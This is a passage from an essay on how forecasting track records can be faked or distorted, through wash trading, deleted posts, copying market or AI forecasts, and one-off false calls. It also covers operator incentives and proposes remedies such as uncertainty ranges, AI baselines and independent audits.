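Identity checks are a more direct remedy because they can limit each person to one account. Polymarket shows what can happen without them. Fortune (2025) reported on a Columbia University study of wash trading there, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy. The researchers estimated that 45% of all sports trading was fictitious, and blamed the lack of fees and the ease of controlling several pseudonymous wallets. Someone could use the same wallets to manufacture a lucky record cheaply.

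But identity checks would deter some of the people worth hearing from, such as officials and employees who can't forecast under their own names. A platform could check names privately and show only pseudonyms, if users trust it with the information. It could also check only users who want extra reach and let everyone else forecast without a check. A cheat could still borrow friends' identities, but probably not enough of them to run a thousand accounts.

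The easiest remedy is to show the uncertainty in each record. A pundit with 12 correct calls out of 20 has a record of 60%, give or take 22 points, while one with 120 out of 200 has 60%, give or take 7. If these ranges were shown, most pundits would be tied for years. That would make the leaderboard dull, so a platform that wants people to keep checking it may prefer to leave the ranges out.

### Skill at something else

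Even a record that reflects real skill may not show skill at forecasting. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that 44% of the Polymarket accounts classed as skilled on one set of events kept that rating on another, compared with about 10% of skilled mutual fund managers. But the 54,477 accounts it classed as skilled include arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences without needing to predict events, and some accounts whose profits are consistent with inside information.

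*Whether Is Not When* (2026) separates profit from betting on whether an event will happen from profit from betting on when. It estimates that almost no accounts were truly skilled at predicting whether, while between 1.4% and 3.8% were skilled at timing. Timing skill also lasted. Of the accounts that did well on the earlier half of the events, 22.5% still did significantly well on the later half, against 9.0% of the others. So someone who follows a rich account's view on whether a war will start may be trusting a person who is mainly good at predicting dates. A separate score for timing would help, but it would reduce the sample size behind each score, as separate scores for each subject do.

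### Deleted and missing forecasts

After the 2014 World Cup final, a Twitter account appeared to have predicted that Germany would win 1–0 in extra time with a goal from Mario Götze, and offered this as proof that FIFA was corrupt. Maloy (2014), in *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud*, relayed the likely method. A person posts every plausible outcome from a locked account, deletes the wrong ones after the match and then unlocks the account. Somebody had taken a screenshot of the wrong guesses before they were deleted.

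The statistician Thomas Lumley (2014) pointed out in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* that Twitter can prove that you made a prediction, but not that you didn't also make a different one. He would trust an old post only if many people had shared it before the event, or if a single post had described something massively improbable, such as Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the World Cup semi-final.

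Trackers can save a copy of each forecast when they first find it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily news page on a small tracking site, links each item to an archived copy of its source. An outside tracker will still miss any forecast deleted before it saves a copy, but a platform such as X has every post. X could count only forecasts that were public from the start, and keep counting them if the posts are later deleted. People sometimes delete posts for good reasons, such as harassment, so it would be fairer to keep only the question, the probability and the date from a deleted post.

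Records that other people assemble have a similar gap, because a pundit's critics can choose to submit only the failures. The tracker can instead draw a random sample of the pundit's output, as the Hamilton students did, though this makes the record smaller.

### Copying the crowd

Forecasters can also build a good record without using any judgement of their own. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), people on Metaculus once generally lost points only if they were both wrong and confident. The best way to climb the leaderboard was to predict on as many questions as possible, and at least one of the top ten did worse per question than the community. The paper treats it as a minor problem when newcomers start near the community's forecast and adjust it a little, since their changes may improve it and they get a lot of practice.

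Metaculus now hides the community's forecast at the start of many questions, usually for two or three days. According to Metaculus, a simple bot that enters 50% until the forecast appears will score quite poorly. But readers can't see the forecast during those days either, which may be when the story is in the news. Hiding the forecast also doesn't stop anyone from copying a price on Polymarket.

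Another approach is to remove the benefit of copying market prices. When an AI system skips a market question, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) fills in the crowd's forecast, so nobody benefits from collecting the prices themselves. A tracker could go further and score everyone by how much they improved on the market price.

Dominus calculated that someone who submitted the market prices shown to forecasters would score 70.93 on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below that score. In a stricter test that allowed for luck across 527 forecasters, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. An AI system from the company Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median came closest.

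This is probably the fairest test of whether a forecaster adds anything, but few pundits would volunteer for a score that is usually negative.

### Copying an AI

Copying an AI forecaster is now about as good as copying an expert. Metaculus has run tournaments between AI and professional forecasters since 2024, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest results. The table shows how far a team of the best AI forecasters trailed a team of professionals per question, on a scale based on the log score.

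| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | Were the professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A gap of 20 points is like giving a 50% chance to an event that later happens, when the professionals had given it 61%, while a gap of 0.26 is like giving it 50% when they had given it 50.1%. People took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking, so some individuals are still ahead. But in August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup.

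The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached the same conclusion in July. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. It also noted that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Dominus's figures partly support the second complaint, because ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it. The Metaculus results show the same parity without relying on a two-year-old human score.

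Hiding the crowd's forecast can't stop pundits from copying an AI, because they can ask one in private. A tracker could instead run a strong AI on each question when the pundit posts a forecast, save its answer, and score the pundit on how much more accurate they were than the AI. A pundit who copied that AI would score zero, while one with useful information the AI lacked would score above zero.

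The tracker would then have to choose and pay for an AI, and some users would buy a better one. Astral Codex Ten describes companies that sell specialised forecasters, which are slower and more expensive than ordinary chatbots. If the tracker's AI gives a probability of 60% and a better system correctly gives 65%, a customer who copies the better system can expect to gain 0.0025 per question. A bot could collect that tiny gain on thousands of questions, so a tracker should ignore very small margins, although some honest experts will have margins that small.

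It could also publish how often each person's forecasts match the AI's. Dominus did this with market prices and found that 67% of one leading entry's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. But as Dominus stresses, a close match doesn't prove copying, because two well-informed forecasters will often agree.

Copying other people's forecasts does no harm to readers who only want a good probability. The greater danger is that somebody could copy forecasts about football and interest rates to give a whole network of propaganda accounts excellent records.

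### Spending a reputation on one false call

A forecaster can also build a good record honestly and then use it to make a false forecast believable. Suppose a pundit with 200 settled forecasts and an average Brier score of 0.15 claims that an event has a 99% chance when they believe it has a 5% chance. If the event doesn't happen, that forecast scores 0.98, but the pundit's average rises only from 0.150 to 0.154, a change few readers would notice.

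The pundit could make money long before then. They might spend $10,000 on contracts that cost 50 cents each and pay $10 if the event happens. If their followers then push the price to $1, the pundit can sell for $20,000. The pundit may not need to post, since Jia and Sun describe services that identify profitable Polymarket wallets so that others can copy their trades. The owner of a popular wallet could buy, wait for the copiers to raise the price and sell to them.

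Harsher scoring is a weak deterrent. Under the log score, a failed forecast of 99% loses 4.6 points, but over 200 forecasts that changes the average by only about 0.02. Removing a pundit's extra reach after one very confident mistake would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also punish honest forecasters, since even a well-calibrated one who says 99% a hundred times should expect to be wrong once. And it wouldn't deter pundits who are about to retire, because they have no future reach to lose.

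Warning readers when the claim appears would do more good. If the pundit says 99% and the crowd says 5%, the platform can show both numbers. The warning would also appear on claims by contrarians who are right, as Alfred Wegener was about continental drift, but readers could still decide to believe them. The platform could require pundits to disclose any bets on the events they forecast, though it would struggle to enforce the rule when traders use pseudonymous wallets. It could also limit how much extra reach any single forecast gets from its author's record, so that a trusted account can't spread a lie to ten times its usual audience.

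### The operator's own incentives

The organisation that keeps the records may also benefit from distorting them, which it can do without falsifying any scores. A platform that earns money from views or trades will make more from a question about whether a senator will be arrested than from one about next month's inflation. If it promotes the question about the senator, it will get more forecasts on scandals, and its best-known forecasters will be those who are good at predicting scandals.

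Polymarket, which settled real bets, also paid for staged videos that made winning look easy and presented false track records. *Internal videos show how Polymarket trained creators on fake bets* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the company often paid by the view, and that one creator received $10 for every 1,000 views. *Paid Influencers Faked Polymarket Jackpots on Copycat Websites* (IBTimes UK) describes a video in which a student celebrates winning $100,000 because Donald Trump had said "McDonald's". The video used footage that was about two months old, and every real account that made the same bet lost.

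Other operators have different weaknesses.

| Operator | Main source of money | What it may be tempted to do | What it could do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social platform, such as X | Attention | Promote heated questions and protect popular accounts | Show scores where people already read |
| Prediction market, such as Polymarket | Trading | Promote exciting bets and advertise winners | Supply a price to compare forecasts with |
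| Research institute, such as the Forecasting Research Institute | Donors | Publicise results that attract more funding | Publish its data and methods |
| Seller of forecasts, such as Good Judgment | Clients | Choose tests that favour its own forecasters | Recruit skilled people for comparison |

A sensible arrangement would have the platform supply the posts and display the scores, and an independent institute choose the questions and calculate the results. But the institute would depend on the platform for access, which X has shown it can withdraw overnight.

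Open data lets outsiders check the calculations. Dominus noticed that the superforecasters' index on ForecastBench had fallen by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and their margin over the market hadn't changed. The index fell because its scale depends on how difficult the whole pool of questions is. Nothing suggests that the Forecasting Research Institute meant to mislead anyone, and Dominus could trace the cause because the institute publishes its forecasts and code. On a commercial site with secret formulas, users would see only that someone's score had dropped. However, publishing everything also exposes what individuals predicted and lets cheats study the formula.

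Outside auditors can check what open data doesn't show, such as whether the rulings were right. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes per question, so checking 300 randomly chosen rulings at that rate would take 65 hours. If about 5% of rulings were wrong, that sample would estimate the error rate to within roughly 2.5 percentage points. Auditors should also compare the questions a platform promotes with a random selection of those it could have promoted.

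An operator shouldn't audit itself. Polymarket told Angelo that it was conducting a "comprehensive audit" of its promotional content, but the public had only its word for that. Governments can't be relied on to do the job instead. In June a sports-betting lawyer said in *Polymarket allegedly faked trades* (Grigera Naón, 2026) that the Trump administration was unlikely to investigate, yet by late July Angelo was reporting that American regulators were investigating.

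A cap on the extra reach that any record can earn would make cheating less profitable. If each of 1,024 accounts costs a dollar to open and run, manufacturing a flawless record is profitable only if the extra reach is worth more than $1,024. A cap would also reduce the damage from a biased operator, since a distorted score could change only a small part of what people see. But if the cap is too low, the extra reach won't outweigh the attention that pundits gain by exaggerating.

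The platform could ease this conflict by basing the bonus on the lower end of the uncertainty range for each person's accuracy, so that the bonus grows with the evidence. Under this rule, 12 correct calls out of 20 would earn nothing, and 120 out of 200 would earn the bonus for 53% accuracy. Lucky accounts would get very little, and faking a long record would take much more work. But honest newcomers would also have to wait, since someone who is right 60% of the time and makes 20 checkable forecasts a year would need about five years to earn any bonus.
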